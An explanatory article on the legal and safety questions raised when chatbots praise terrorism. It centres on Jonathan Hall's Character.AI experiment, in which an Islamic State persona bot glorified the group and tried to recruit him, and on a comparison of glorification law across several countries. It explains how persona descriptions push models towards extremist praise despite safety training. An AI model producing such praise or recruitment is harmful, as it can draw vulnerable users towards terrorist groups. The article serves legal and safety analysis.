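# Chatbots that praise terrorism without calling for violence: the legal and safety questions

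## A chatbot that praised Islamic State, and the terms of the dispute

A chatbot is a program that holds typed conversations. Most run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text how words tend to follow one another. A chatbot can praise a terrorist group or an attack without asking anyone to commit violence. This can happen because a user has led the conversation that way or because someone has set the chatbot up to play an extremist.

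People disagree about what should follow when a chatbot praises terrorism without calling for violence. Some want a new criminal offence for whoever builds such a chatbot. Others would put a legal duty on the company that offers it to the public. Some would leave the problem to the safety work of the developers who train the models. Others think the law should tolerate such praise, even when a machine generates it.

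### Hall's experiment

Jonathan Hall KC, a senior barrister, brought the question to a wide public in Britain while he was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The reviewer examines how the terrorism laws work in practice and reports to Parliament. Hall held the post from May 2019 until the former judge Rupert Jones took over on 23 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026).

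On 1 January 2024 Hall published an article in the Daily Telegraph about his conversations on Character.AI, a website where people talk to chatbots that other users have created. He had posed as an ordinary member of the public. One bot was named Abu Mohammad al-Adna, and its profile described it as a senior leader of Islamic State, which the UK has proscribed (banned by law as a terrorist organisation). DailyAI's *New laws required for AI-related terrorism, says UK government advisor* (2024) quotes Hall's account, in which the bot first tried to recruit him. It then "did not stint" in glorifying the group, professed "total dedication and devotion" to it, and said it was ready to lay down what Hall called its "(virtual) life".

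Hall also made a bot modelled on Osama bin Laden and quickly deleted it. He said it showed an "unbounded enthusiasm" for terrorism, a phrase quoted in the BBC's *Urgent need for terrorism AI laws, warns think tank*. He thought the makers of the bots he came across were probably after shock value or experimenting, perhaps with some satire mixed in, and did not suppose they were jihadists. Kye Allen, a researcher on the far right, takes a similar view of al-Adna in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025), and calls the experiment "crude but telling".

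Character.AI answered that safety was a top priority and that the episode did not reflect the platform it was trying to build. It said that its terms of service forbade hate speech and extremism, and that its products should never produce responses that encourage users to harm others. According to LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024), Hall had found that the terms prohibited human users from submitting content that promotes terrorism but did not cover what the bots generated. Both accounts can be right, because a company can forbid its users to post extremist material and train its models towards safe answers without having any term that governs those answers. More recent terms, recorded by the tracking site ConductAtlas, address generated text mainly through disclaimers: AI chats "by their nature, are unpredictable", the company does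 not screen content in advance, and the user bears the risk of relying on it.

Hall concluded that nobody had committed a crime. He wrote that only human beings can commit terrorism offences and that it was hard to identify a person whom the law could hold responsible for the bot's statements. An anonymous user had set up the persona, the company had supplied the model and the website, and Hall had typed the messages, but none of them had composed the praise. Hall wanted new laws that could reach both the creators of such bots and the sites that host them. His later proposal, in his annual report of July 2025, is narrower.

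In the al-Adna conversation, the bot praised a terrorist group and asked a particular person to join it. Much of the later discussion conflates these two acts. The BBC led with the recruitment. The Naked Scientists' *AI chatbots found to endorse terrorism*, a broadcast interview about the same experiment, mentioned only the endorsement in its title. TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation* reported the glorification directly alongside the finding that no crime had occurred. Readers could therefore get a different idea of what the law had failed to catch depending on which account they read. Someone who finds recruitment intolerable may not object to praise, so it matters which of the two a new rule would address.

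The experiment is limited evidence. It shows that in late 2023 a member of the public could get such text from a popular website without special skill, but not how common the text was. The BBC and DailyAI accounts quote a few of the bot's words without the messages Hall typed to obtain them, and LBC quotes neither side of the conversation, so readers cannot judge whether a leading question prompted the invitation to join.

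### How a chatbot comes to produce such text

The gap matters because a chatbot's replies depend heavily on what the user types. A language model composes its answer one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far, *c*, and assigns a probability P(*w* | *c*) to every word *w* that might come next. The program picks a word, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This procedure doesn't require a belief about Islamic State. When people say that a bot praises or recruits, they are describing the text it produces.

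A persona works by changing *c*. According to Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, a Character.AI user creates a character by choosing a name, a picture and a description, and other users can then talk to it. Systems of this kind typically give the model the description as text before the conversation, and the person chatting may never see it. Suppose the model has written "the attack was". With a neutral description, the chance that the next word is "heroic" might be one in ten thousand. With a description of a proud militant commander, it might be one in three. (These figures are invented to show the direction of the effect.) The same method produces a convincing Napoleon, a patient language tutor or the villain of a crime story. A developer can also alter the model itself by training it further on chosen material, including extremist material, but an ordinary user who writes a persona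 does not do this.

The developer's safety training can counteract the persona description. Character.AI told the BBC that it trained its models in a way that "optimises for safe responses", which means making some continuations less probable whatever the description contains. Whether the persona or the training has more influence in a given exchange depends on the model, the wording of the description and the conversation.

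The user's messages, known as prompts, are then part of *c* too. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) writes that even where somebody has removed a bot's restraints or trained it to sympathise with terrorists, the output "overwhelmingly depends" on whether the user asks about cake recipes or murder, so a bin Laden bot will supply a recipe for lemon sponge if asked for one. He adds that chatbots pander to a user's biases, so a bot is likely to repeat a user's grievance back with approval.

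Allen's own conversations on Character.AI show that a persona's name can be a poor guide to its output. A bot modelled on Julius Evola, the Italian philosopher who called himself a "superfascist", recommended an Australian neo-Nazi network as a place to start. Another, based on a genre of far-right memes, praised the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement while disavowing violence. A third had the name that probably suggested the most danger, an altered version of the name of the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, but when Allen asked whether it was modelled on him, it replied with nonsense about a thermal camera and glitter.

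So nobody knows the exact words of a reply in advance. Hall makes this point about everyone in the chain, from those who train the model to the person typing, and much of his legal argument rests on it. If the program picks the most likely word nine times out of ten at every step of a 100-word reply, the chance of getting the one reply made up entirely of most likely words is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 1 in 38,000. But the gist of a reply is far easier to foresee than its wording. A person who describes a character as a devoted Islamic State commander has good reason to expect it to speak well of Islamic State. One point of disagreement is whether the law should require a person to foresee the wording or only the gist, and how the model works does not settle that.

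### From reporting to operational help

"Extremist output" includes many kinds of speech. The table lists them from furthest from an attack to closest. The examples in the right-hand column all concern the same past bombing.

| Kind of speech | What the words do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | State what happened, or what a group claims, without taking its side | The text gives the date, the number of dead and the bombers' stated reasons |
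| Sympathy | Express fellow feeling for a cause or grievance | The text calls the bombers' grievance just and passes no judgment on the bombing |
| Praise | Approve of the group or the act | The text calls the bombing heroic |
| Indirect encouragement | Give the audience a likely inducement to terrorism without asking for it | The text calls the bombing heroic and holds up the bombers as a model for young people now |
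| Direct call | Urge others to commit violence | The text tells readers to carry out a bombing themselves |
| Recruitment | Solicit a particular person to join, support or act for the group | The text asks this reader to join the bombers' organisation |
| Operational help | Make an attack easier to carry out | The text helps the reader to choose a target or a method |

Some of the usual terms cover more than one row. *Endorsement* here means any output in which a chatbot speaks in favour of a terrorist group or act, in its own voice or in a role. It starts at praise and can accompany anything in the rows below. *Glorification* is praise or celebration of terrorist acts. It belongs in the third row, but some laws punish it only if the audience could infer that it should copy the acts, and under those laws it belongs in the fourth. *Incitement* corresponds roughly to the direct call, though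 countries differ on how direct the call must be and how imminent the violence.

The ordering is only a rough guide. A bot can give operational help in a neutral tone, without any praise. It may invite someone to join a group and ask only for money or attendance at a meeting, which is arguably further from violence than a direct call to kill. Whether praise amounts to indirect encouragement depends less on the words than on who hears them and how those people would understand them.

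Most of the argument is about that boundary. There is little dispute, at least in principle, about the top of the table. Journalists and historians must be able to report, and Hall himself would not apply terrorism offences to mere sympathy. His report confines liability for propaganda to content that encourages acts of terrorism, invites support for a proscribed organisation or has operational use. He notes that much of what terrorist groups circulate, including branded propaganda and pictures of atrocities, often falls outside those categories. There is also little dispute, at the bottom of the table, that helping to plan an attack is serious. Praise falls between the two, and evidence about either is easily mistaken for evidence about praise. For example, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models had failed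 a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, but the headline concerned operational help. A model could give such help and still decline to call a bombing heroic, or refuse to help and still praise the bombing.

### The commander bot

A hypothetical case separates praise from other kinds of speech. A user of a character site writes a persona for a "commander" in a proscribed organisation, a man proud of his past, and makes it available to others. Months later, a second user asks the bot about a bombing the organisation carried out years ago. The bot answers that the bombing was heroic. It doesn't suggest that anyone should do the same, and it asks the user for nothing. No one else sees the exchange.

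Hall calls this kind of exchange a closed loop, meaning that one person talks with a chatbot and nothing passes to anyone else. He thinks the conversation as described involves no terrorism offence by anyone.

The case deliberately leaves some facts open. The second user might be a historian, a novelist trying out a character, or a lonely fifteen-year-old who already admires the group. The first user might have meant the commander as a joke. One reader might take the word "heroic" as period colour and another as a hint. Anyone who would forbid this conversation has to explain which of these facts matter and how a company or a court would establish them, while those who would permit it have to accept the chatbot giving the same answer to the fifteen-year-old.

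Three variants each change one thing.

In the public-feed variant, the bot posts the same words as a comment on a social network, where thousands of people can read them. Hall treats this separately from the closed loop because the text now reaches other people, which several speech offences require. It is still hard to say who published it, since the person who prompted the bot did not know what it would write.

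In the joining variant, the conversation is private again. The bot calls the bombing heroic, then invites the user to join the organisation. Of the three variants, this is the closest to what Hall reported about al-Adna, although in that case the invitation came before the praise.

In the planning variant, the user mentions wanting to carry out a similar attack, and the bot helps work out how. Removing the praise would not make the conversation much less dangerous. UK law is also clearer in this case, because a person who prepares an attack commits an offence whether the help came from a chatbot, a book or a friend.

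## What the law punishes when a person praises terrorism

Suppose a man, rather than a chatbot, sincerely calls an old bombing heroic, speaking only for himself and asking nobody to do anything. Whether he has committed a crime depends on the country and often on who was listening. He almost certainly has not in the United States, but he probably has in France if he spoke in public. In Britain and Australia, a prosecutor would need more than the praise, such as a prospect that listeners would copy the attack or come to support the group behind it.

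### Encouraging terrorism in the UK

In 2006, after the London bombings of 7 July 2005, the UK Parliament made it an offence to encourage terrorism. According to the explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, section 1 created this offence because a Council of Europe convention obliges states to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence". The common law already punished people who incited others to commit an offence. Section 1 applies at an earlier stage, to words that might lead to an attack nobody has yet planned.

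The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (Hall, 2026) sets out the elements of the offence. The defendant must have published a statement to members of the public, in any country, in speech, in writing, online or as an image. A meeting that anyone can pay to enter counts as public, but a conversation between two friends at home would not. A reasonable person must be likely to understand the statement as encouraging some of that audience, directly or indirectly, to commit, prepare or instigate acts of terrorism. The encouragement can concern terrorism in general, and the prosecutor need not show that anyone was in fact encouraged.

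Praise comes in through a special rule in section 1(3) of the *Terrorism Act 2006*. A statement counts as indirect encouragement if:

- it glorifies the commission or preparation of terrorist acts, whether in the past, in the future or generally; and
- one could reasonably expect members of the public to infer that the speaker is glorifying conduct that they should emulate "in existing circumstances".

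Calling a bombing heroic easily meets the first condition, but the emulation condition is much harder to meet. Hall gives the example of praising the Irish Republican Army (IRA) attacks of the 1970s, which is not automatically an offence but becomes one if it amounts to a call to copy those attacks today. He concedes that this "can be a fine distinction".

The court has to consider the whole statement and the circumstances in which the defendant published it. A guest on a history podcast who calls a 1974 bombing heroic gives listeners little reason to think that they should plant a bomb. The same words might well give them a reason at a rally for a group that is still planting bombs. A closer case is an example of glorification from Hall's 2026 explanation, in which someone circulates a picture of the Christchurch mosque attacker online and calls him a "hero". This probably meets the emulation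 condition more easily than praise of the 1970s IRA does, because one person acting alone could attempt the same kind of attack now.

The defendant must also have intended to encourage members of the public or have been reckless about it, meaning that he knew of the risk and unreasonably took it. But someone who hopes to inspire attacks commits no offence under section 1 if no reasonable person would take the statement he publishes as encouragement.

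If the prosecutor can prove only recklessness, the defendant has a defence if he shows that the statement neither expressed his views nor had his endorsement, and that this was clear at the time. A broadcaster who replays a terrorist leader's speech could use this defence. Hall notes that no reported case has involved it. The maximum sentence for the offence is 15 years.

Section 2 of the Act covers people who sell, lend, send or otherwise circulate a "terrorist publication", or who provide a service through which others can obtain one. A publication can be anything recorded that people can read, hear or watch. It is a terrorist publication if a reasonable person would be likely to take it as encouraging terrorism, and the same emulation test applies to praise. It is also a terrorist publication if it is likely to be useful in an attack and its recipients would see that as its main purpose.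 The defendant must again have acted with intention or recklessness.

Section 2 does not require a public audience. A man who sends a friend a video that praises a bombing has circulated a publication, and the jury would consider whether the friend could infer that he should copy the bombing. Section 2 does not cover a man who only praises the bombing to his friend over dinner, because he has not circulated a publication.

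### Why Hall opposed an offence of glorification alone

Parliament could drop the emulation condition and punish praise by itself. Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, considered this in his November 2023 *Report on Terrorism Legislation and Protests*, after some people at pro-Palestinian demonstrations had appeared to approve of the Hamas attacks of 7 October. He thought it impossible to formulate such an offence "within acceptable limits".

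His main difficulty was that an offence of glorifying terrorism would catch people who admire historical acts such as Nelson Mandela's actions against apartheid, which fall within the UK's wide statutory definition of terrorism. Exempting praise for acts more than 20 years old would not solve this, because it would also exempt praise for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parliament could instead confine the offence to attacks by proscribed organisations, but it would then cover a placard praising 11 September and not one praising the Christchurch murders, which were committed by a lone attacker.

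Hall also objected on practical grounds that thousands of people online, and perhaps millions, glorify violence because they enjoy being transgressive. The police would have to either divert large resources to them or ignore the new offence.

The practical objection would be weaker against a minor offence that the police seldom used. The historical one is harder to answer, though "impossible" is a judgement about which limits are acceptable. France has punished the glorification of certain crimes since 1893 and accepts the breadth that Hall rejects. The British government has since commissioned Hall to carry out an *Independent Review of Section 1 Terrorism Act 2006*. The *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover, among other things, how the offence should operate online and whether it needs changing.

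### Supporting a proscribed organisation

Other UK offences concern support for a group. Under section 12(1) of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, it is an offence to invite support for a proscribed organisation, other than support limited to money or property. Support includes approval or endorsement as well as practical help, but the speaker must knowingly ask other people for it. In the preacher Anjem Choudary's case at the Court of Appeal in 2016, both sides accepted that the section did not cover a speaker who merely expressed his own support for a group.

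The police told Parliament in 2018 that this left a gap. A senior counter-terrorism officer described a man who had made clear in a speech that he supported Islamic State and had said nobody should feel sorry for the British people killed in Tunisia. He had not invited anyone to do anything, so prosecutors could not use section 12(1). Parliament responded in 2019 by adding section 12(1A), which applies to a person who expresses an opinion or belief "supportive of a proscribed organisation" and is reckless as to whether this will encourage someone else to support it.

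In the UK Supreme Court's *R v ABJ; R v BDN* (2026), the judges broke section 12(1A) into seven ingredients. A jury must be sure of all of them:

1. The defendant expressed an opinion or belief.
2. On a natural and reasonable understanding of the words in their setting, that opinion supported an organisation.
3. The defendant knew that it did.
4. The organisation was on the proscribed list at the time.
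5. There was a risk that the words would encourage someone to whom the defendant directed them to support the organisation.
6. The defendant knew of that risk.
7. It was objectively unreasonable to take the risk, in the circumstances the defendant knew of.

The defendant need not know that the organisation is proscribed. But sharing one of its aims does not in itself amount to supporting it. The court gave the examples that someone can favour a united Ireland without supporting the IRA, or a Palestinian state without supporting Hamas. A responsible discussion that placed the attacks of 7 October in the history of the conflict would not count as support for Hamas either, even if it made the attacks more understandable.

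The two appellants' cases show how hard the elements of the offence can be to prove when a speaker praises an act. ABJ, a young woman, gave a speech in Brighton on 8 October 2023. She called the previous day's events a "victory" and said that people should celebrate such acts of resistance, but she did not mention Hamas. BDN stood outside Downing Street with a placard naming Hamas and said through a loudhailer that he supported armed resistance. Both denied the offence, and neither had stood trial when the Supreme Court ruled.

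The judges rejected the argument that section 12(1A) is incompatible with freedom of expression, but they pointed out possible weaknesses in both prosecutions. A jury might doubt that ABJ had expressed support for Hamas, or that she had done so knowingly, because she said she did not know who was responsible for the attacks. In BDN's case, a jury might doubt that there was more than a minimal risk of tourists and passers-by coming to support the cause. The court told trial judges to be "robust" in stopping cases in which no reasonable jury could be sure of every ingredient of the offence.

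Praise for an attack can fall under section 12(1A) when the listeners know which group carried it out and the praise extends to that group. Hall adds that praise for a lone attacker never can, because the government proscribes only groups. Section 1 of the 2006 Act is not limited to groups, but it requires a public audience, while a person can commit the section 12 offences in private. Someone who praises a bombing to one impressionable guest at home therefore does not commit the section 1 offence, but may commit the one in section 12(1A). Both section 12 offences carry up to 14 years in prison.

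Under section 13 of the 2000 Act, a person commits an offence by wearing clothing or displaying an article in public in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion that he supports a proscribed organisation. Since 2019 the section has also covered publishing an image of such an article. The prosecutor need not prove that the defendant knew what suspicion he was arousing, so the maximum sentence is much lower, at six months. Section 13 does not apply to words alone. Hall suggests this is because a flag or a uniform is more durable and effective publicity than a shout, and because legislators should be especially careful about criminalising speech.

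### The European minimum, France and Spain

In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2017/541* sets minimum rules for criminal law in most member states. Article 5 requires them to punish a person who, with intent to incite a terrorist offence, distributes a message to the public that advocates such offences directly or indirectly, "such as by the glorification of terrorist acts". The message must also cause a danger that someone may commit such an offence, but no one has to have committed one as a result.

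Glorifying terrorism is one way of committing the offence, but a speaker who glorifies an attack without intending to incite another attack does not commit it. When courts assess the danger, they should consider who wrote the message, who received it, the context, and how significant and credible the danger is. The directive's preamble excludes from the offence radical or controversial views in debate on sensitive political questions, and it protects reporting and scholarship.

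The directive is narrower than section 1 in the UK. It requires an intention to incite, while a British prosecutor can rely on recklessness. It also requires that the words cause a danger, while the British offence depends on how a reasonable person would understand them. But the directive sets only a minimum, and member states can punish more speech than it requires.

Article 421-2-5 of the French penal code makes it an offence to provoke terrorist acts directly or to make a public *apologie* of them, which means defending or extolling them. The code does not define *apologie*, but French courts have held that a person commits it by publicly inciting others to judge a terrorist offence or its perpetrator favourably. The courts do not require the audience to infer that it should copy the act. According to Cahn (2024), a French legal scholar, the speaker need not share the terrorists' project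 either. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, or seven years and €100,000 if the speaker used a public online service.

A United Nations special rapporteur who visited France in 2018 criticised the breadth of its *apologie* provisions. She reported that 85 per cent of terrorism-related offences there fell under them. She was especially troubled that a person could break the law just by expressing a favourable moral judgment of terrorism, and was concerned that the authorities had often used the law against minors.

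Article 578 of the Spanish penal code punishes anyone who publicly extols or justifies terrorist offences or the people who took part in them, or who humiliates the victims. In 2016 the Spanish Constitutional Court narrowed the offence, holding that the state can punish such speech only where it encourages, at least indirectly, a situation of risk for other people, their rights or the system of freedoms. Judges must therefore look for a risk that Article 578 does not mention, though it can be much less specific than the prospect of a particular attack.

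### Three cases in Strasbourg

People convicted in these countries can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict speech only if the restriction is based on a law whose effects people can foresee, pursues a legitimate aim, and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society.

In *Leroy v. France* (2008), a cartoonist drew the attack on the World Trade Center on the day it happened. His caption, adapted from an advertising slogan, said in effect that everyone had dreamt of it and Hamas had done it. A newspaper published the drawing two days later. The French courts fined him for complicity in *apologie*, and he replied that he had meant to illustrate the decline of American imperialism. The Strasbourg judges found no violation. As the UK Supreme Court reads the case, they considered the cartoon's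 objective meaning and possible effect at that moment, and gave little weight to the artist's intent. The UK court also thought that similar facts might support a charge under section 12(1A).

Jean-Marc Rouillan's case comes closest to praise with no call to act. Rouillan had belonged to Action directe, a far-left terrorist group, and spent 25 years in prison. In a radio interview in February 2016, he called the men who had attacked Paris the year before "very courageous", but added that one could be absolutely against their reactionary ideas. The trial court accepted that he had expressed no sympathy for Islamic State but still convicted him. On appeal he received 18 months in prison, ten of them suspended.

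In *Rouillan c. France* (2022), the Strasbourg court agreed that Rouillan had not directly incited violence, but held that his words amounted to indirect incitement because they were laudatory. The judges relied heavily on the circumstances: the country was still in shock, the threat of further attacks was high, and Rouillan himself had acknowledged that the station had many young listeners who could easily be won over by radical Islamists. The court's press release, *Court finds violation of Article 10* (2022), stresses that the judges did not question the principle of punishing him. They found that France had breached Article 10 only because the penalty was too severe, since he had served six months at home under electronic monitoring.

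Rouillan's case might have ended differently in Britain. He distanced himself from the attackers' ideas, which would make it difficult to prove support for an organisation under section 12(1A). Under section 1, a prosecutor would have had to show that listeners could take his remark about courage as a suggestion to do the same. The Strasbourg court found indirect incitement from the praise and its context, without requiring that step.

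Tasio Erkizia Almandoz, a former Basque separatist politician, successfully challenged his conviction itself. He had been the main speaker at a ceremony in honour of a dead member of ETA, the Basque terrorist group, and the Spanish courts sentenced him to a year in prison and barred him from public office for seven years. In *Erkizia Almandoz c. Espagne* (2021), a majority of the Strasbourg judges found that his speech had not incited terrorist violence even indirectly. They concluded that he had neither justified terrorist acts nor praised terrorism, and had been trying to open a democratic path. The judgment protects someone who takes part in a tribute to a terrorist, but it offers much less protection to someone who calls the terrorist's bombings heroic, because the court found that Erkizia had not praised terrorism.

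The court later rejected complaints by two Spanish rappers. Voorhoof's *European Court of Human Rights: Jorge López v. Spain* (2022) reports that the court found López's songs had glorified terrorism and also incited hatred. The other case, *Rivadulla Duró v. Spain* (2023), concerned tweets supporting convicted members of the terrorist group GRAPO. In *Rouillan*, the court had said that prison for speech in a public debate is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as hate speech or incitement to violence. The finding that López incited hatred may explain why the court rejected his complaint even though he had been sentenced to prison.

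### The United States

American courts start from the First Amendment, and the leading case on calls for violence is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, said at a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

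*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the court interprets "imminent". As police cleared a street during an anti-war protest, Gregory Hess said that the demonstrators would take it later. The court overturned his conviction because he had at most advocated illegal action at some indefinite future time. If that statement can be protected, a man who calls a past bombing heroic faces very little legal risk, because he is not advocating any action.

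The law treats the man differently if he works with the group. A federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support", which includes training, expert advice and services, to an organisation the government has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. They also wanted to advocate politically for Kurds in Turkey. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress could forbid such help when a person gives it in coordination with the group or under its direction. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and give the group legitimacy.

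The statute does not cover independent advocacy. Anyone may praise the PKK, argue its case or even join it, as long as they do not also give it material support. The majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could ban independent speech, even if the government showed that it helps terrorist groups. The majority did not decide how much contact turns independent advocacy into coordination, because the plaintiffs had not said how closely they planned to work with the groups. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof that the speaker knew or intended that the help would further the group's terrorist acts.

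Whether praise is a crime under American law therefore depends heavily on the speaker's relationship with the group. A man who calls the bombing heroic of his own accord commits no crime. If he writes the same sentence as a press officer under the group's direction, he may face a long prison term, even though the effect on readers is the same.

### Australia

Australia has moved towards punishing praise, but only where it creates a risk. Section 80.2C of the federal Criminal Code, which Parliament added in 2014, makes it an offence to advocate a terrorist act while reckless as to whether another person will carry one out. At first, to advocate meant to counsel, promote, encourage or urge. In 2023 Parliament widened the definition to include giving instruction, and also praise where there is a substantial risk that it might lead someone else to commit a terrorist act. The same amendment raised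 the maximum sentence from five years to seven. A defence covers people who in good faith publish a report or commentary on a matter of public interest.

The Australian test concerns the likely effect of the praise, while the British test concerns what the public could infer from it, so praise can meet one test and not the other. For example, a reasonable reader might take a sarcastic tribute to a mass murderer as a sick joke, but the tribute could still pose a substantial risk in a forum full of unstable admirers.

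Australian classification law had a test for praise before the criminal law did. Under section 9A of the Classification Act 1995, which Parliament added in 2007, officials must refuse to classify a publication, film or computer game that advocates a terrorist act, and refusal in effect bans its sale. One way a work can advocate a terrorist act is by directly praising one where there is a risk that the praise might lead someone to commit such an act. The risk need not be substantial, and it counts regardless of the person's age or any mental impairment. The section exempts depictions and descriptions that one could reasonably regard as part of public debate, entertainment or satire. The threshold is lower than in the criminal offence, perhaps because the consequence is a ban on the work rather than prison for its maker.

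### One sentence under each law

The table concerns an adult who posts on a public social media page that a bombing was heroic. A proscribed organisation carried it out many years ago, and readers know which one. He means what he writes, has no contact with the group, does not intend to incite anyone and does not suggest that anyone should repeat the attack. The table gives likely outcomes on those facts alone, and in several rows a judge or jury could reasonably disagree.

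| Law | What decides the matter | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| UK, encouragement (2006 Act, section 1) | Whether the public could infer that it should emulate the bombing now | No offence, unless the setting suggests emulation |
| UK, terrorist publications (2006 Act, section 2) | The same inference, by anyone who receives the material | No offence, with the same exception |
| UK, inviting support (2000 Act, section 12(1)) | Whether he knowingly asks others to support the group | No offence |
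| UK, reckless expression of support (2000 Act, section 12(1A)) | Whether the praise extends to the group, and whether he knowingly and unreasonably risks encouraging support for it | Possible offence, depending on the readers and on what he knew |
| UK, display (2000 Act, section 13) | Whether he displays an article, or publishes an image of one, that suggests support for the group | No offence, because he uses only words |
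| EU directive, Article 5 | Intention to incite, and a danger that someone may commit an attack | Member states need not punish him |
| France, *apologie* | Whether he publicly invites a favourable judgment of the act | Probably an offence |
| Spain, Article 578 | Public praise, plus the risk that the Constitutional Court requires | Uncertain; the wording covers him, but the risk may be missing |
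| European Convention, Article 10 | Meaning, context, audience and penalty | A conviction is harder to defend than in *Leroy* or *Rouillan*, because no recent attack heightens the danger; prison is harder still |
| US, *Brandenburg* | Whether he directs his words to imminent lawless action that is likely to follow | The Constitution protects him |
| US, material support | Whether he coordinates with the group | No offence, because he acts independently |
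| Australia, advocating terrorism (section 80.2C) | A substantial risk that the praise might lead someone to attack, and recklessness about it | No offence, unless his readers make that risk substantial |
| Australia, classification (section 9A) | Whether a publication, film or game directly praises the act and creates a risk | If a book contained the sentence, officials would have to refuse classification only if they found such a risk and no exemption applied |

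## The case for a new criminal offence

A British conviction for praising terrorism requires a person who made or circulated the statement and, usually, another person who received it. When a chatbot writes the praise, there may be neither. Supporters of a new offence argue that a person could therefore build a chatbot to spread extremism without breaking any law.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, called for legislation to keep up with online terrorist threats when the BBC reported Hall's experiment in January 2024. It said that the Online Safety Act dealt mainly with social media rather than AI, and that the government should urgently consider AI-specific laws if companies could not show that they had invested enough in making their products safe. The institute also thought that extremist groups were so far making fairly limited use of generative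 AI, which produces text, images or sound.

Such a law need not create a crime. Hall makes the detailed argument about criminal law in an annex to his July 2025 report. He compares generative AI to a "wicked child" that can do harm but is too young to prosecute, so a court must look for a responsible adult. The candidates are the end-user, who is the last person to interact with the system, and everyone upstream, including those who train, adapt, host or distribute it. Hall tests each against the existing offences.

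### The closed loop

In the commander case, the second user asks about an old bombing in a private conversation and reads a reply calling it heroic. Hall finds that a user in this position cannot commit any of the speech offences, however inflammatory his own messages are. Encouraging a chatbot to commit terrorism, or inviting it to support a proscribed organisation, is not a crime. Only the user sees the bot's replies, so he has not published or circulated them.

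A host who praises a bombing and the group behind it to an impressionable guest risks prosecution under section 12(1A) of the Terrorism Act 2000, but if the guest reads the same words from a chatbot, nobody commits the offence. The same is true in the joining variant, because no human has issued the invitation. Terrorism law applies to the conversation only if the user starts preparing an attack, as in the planning variant, ends up possessing instructional material, or adopts the bot's words as his own and sends them to other people.

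Hall is concerned with whoever set up the bot, and does not want to punish the user for the conversation itself. That user may be the lonely fifteen-year-old the law would be trying to protect. Hall also warns that extending the offence of encouraging terrorism to private communications would have far-reaching consequences, some of them undesirable.

Hall knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people. He writes that terrorist chatbots are available "off the shelf", but that their makers present them as fun or satire. He knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed planning an attack, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was talking to a virtual girlfriend.

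### The public feed

In the public-feed variant, the commander's praise reaches other people. Hall accepts that a court might treat this as publication to the public, depending on the number of users and the circumstances. For an offence under the Terrorism Act 2006, the prosecutor would then have to prove that the person who prompted the bot was at least reckless about encouraging terrorism. Hall thinks the prosecutor could not prove this unless the person could predict what the bot would write.

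The section 12 offences present a similar problem, although they do not depend on publication. The prosecutor would have to show that the defendant invited support for a group, or expressed a supportive opinion, through a program whose exact words he did not know in advance. Hall finds it easier to imagine a case under section 13, which concerns displays that arouse suspicion of support for a proscribed organisation. In his example, the suspicion comes from the user's own message, in which he tells a bot that he loves Hamas and asks it for the group's flag to show his online friends.

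Hall's argument is probably weakest on recklessness. Recklessness concerns risk, and a person can know of a risk without knowing what form it will take. Suppose a man writes the persona of a proud commander, connects it to a social network and prompts it to discuss a bombing. He may well realise that it will probably praise the bombing and that some readers may take the praise as encouragement. If the bot did exactly that on Monday and he left it running, he could hardly claim that he didn't foresee a similar post on Tuesday. Hall cites no judgment on whether this would be enough for recklessness. If courts decided that it was, much of the gap on public feeds would close without new legislation. The gap would remain in the closed loop, where the difficulty is the lack of an audience.

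The commander's words also create a difficulty unrelated to AI. They do not suggest that anyone should repeat the bombing, so even a man who posted them himself would be at risk mainly under section 12(1A). That is the only section under which the law may treat the same post differently because a machine composed it.

### The people upstream

The user who wrote the commander's persona, the company that runs the site and the developer of the model are all upstream of the end-user. If any of them had agreed with the end-user to spread terrorist propaganda, a prosecutor could charge everyone in the agreement with conspiracy. Hall gives the example of engineers, graphic artists and marketers working together for Islamic State. The difficulty is prosecuting those upstream when there is no such agreement, or no proof of one.

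Hall concludes that people upstream would not normally be the publishers of what a model later generates. He cites a 2009 libel case in which the High Court held that Google had not published the extracts its search engine displayed automatically. The offence of circulating terrorist publications covers people who provide a service for obtaining them, but he reads this as applying only to publications that already exist. Training a model to express support for a group is not itself an expression of support. If the persona's author had praised the bombing in the bot's public description, that would be his own statement, and the ordinary offences could apply. They are much less likely to cover a description that only calls the character a proud commander.

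The most promising alternative is the Serious Crime Act 2007, under which a person can be guilty of encouraging or assisting an offence that nobody goes on to commit. Section 44 applies if the person intends to help with the offence, and section 45 applies if they believe that someone will commit it and that their act will help. If a man gives a friend a model trained to write propaganda, intending the friend to use it to publish posts that encourage terrorism, section 44 can apply to him even if the friend never uses the model.

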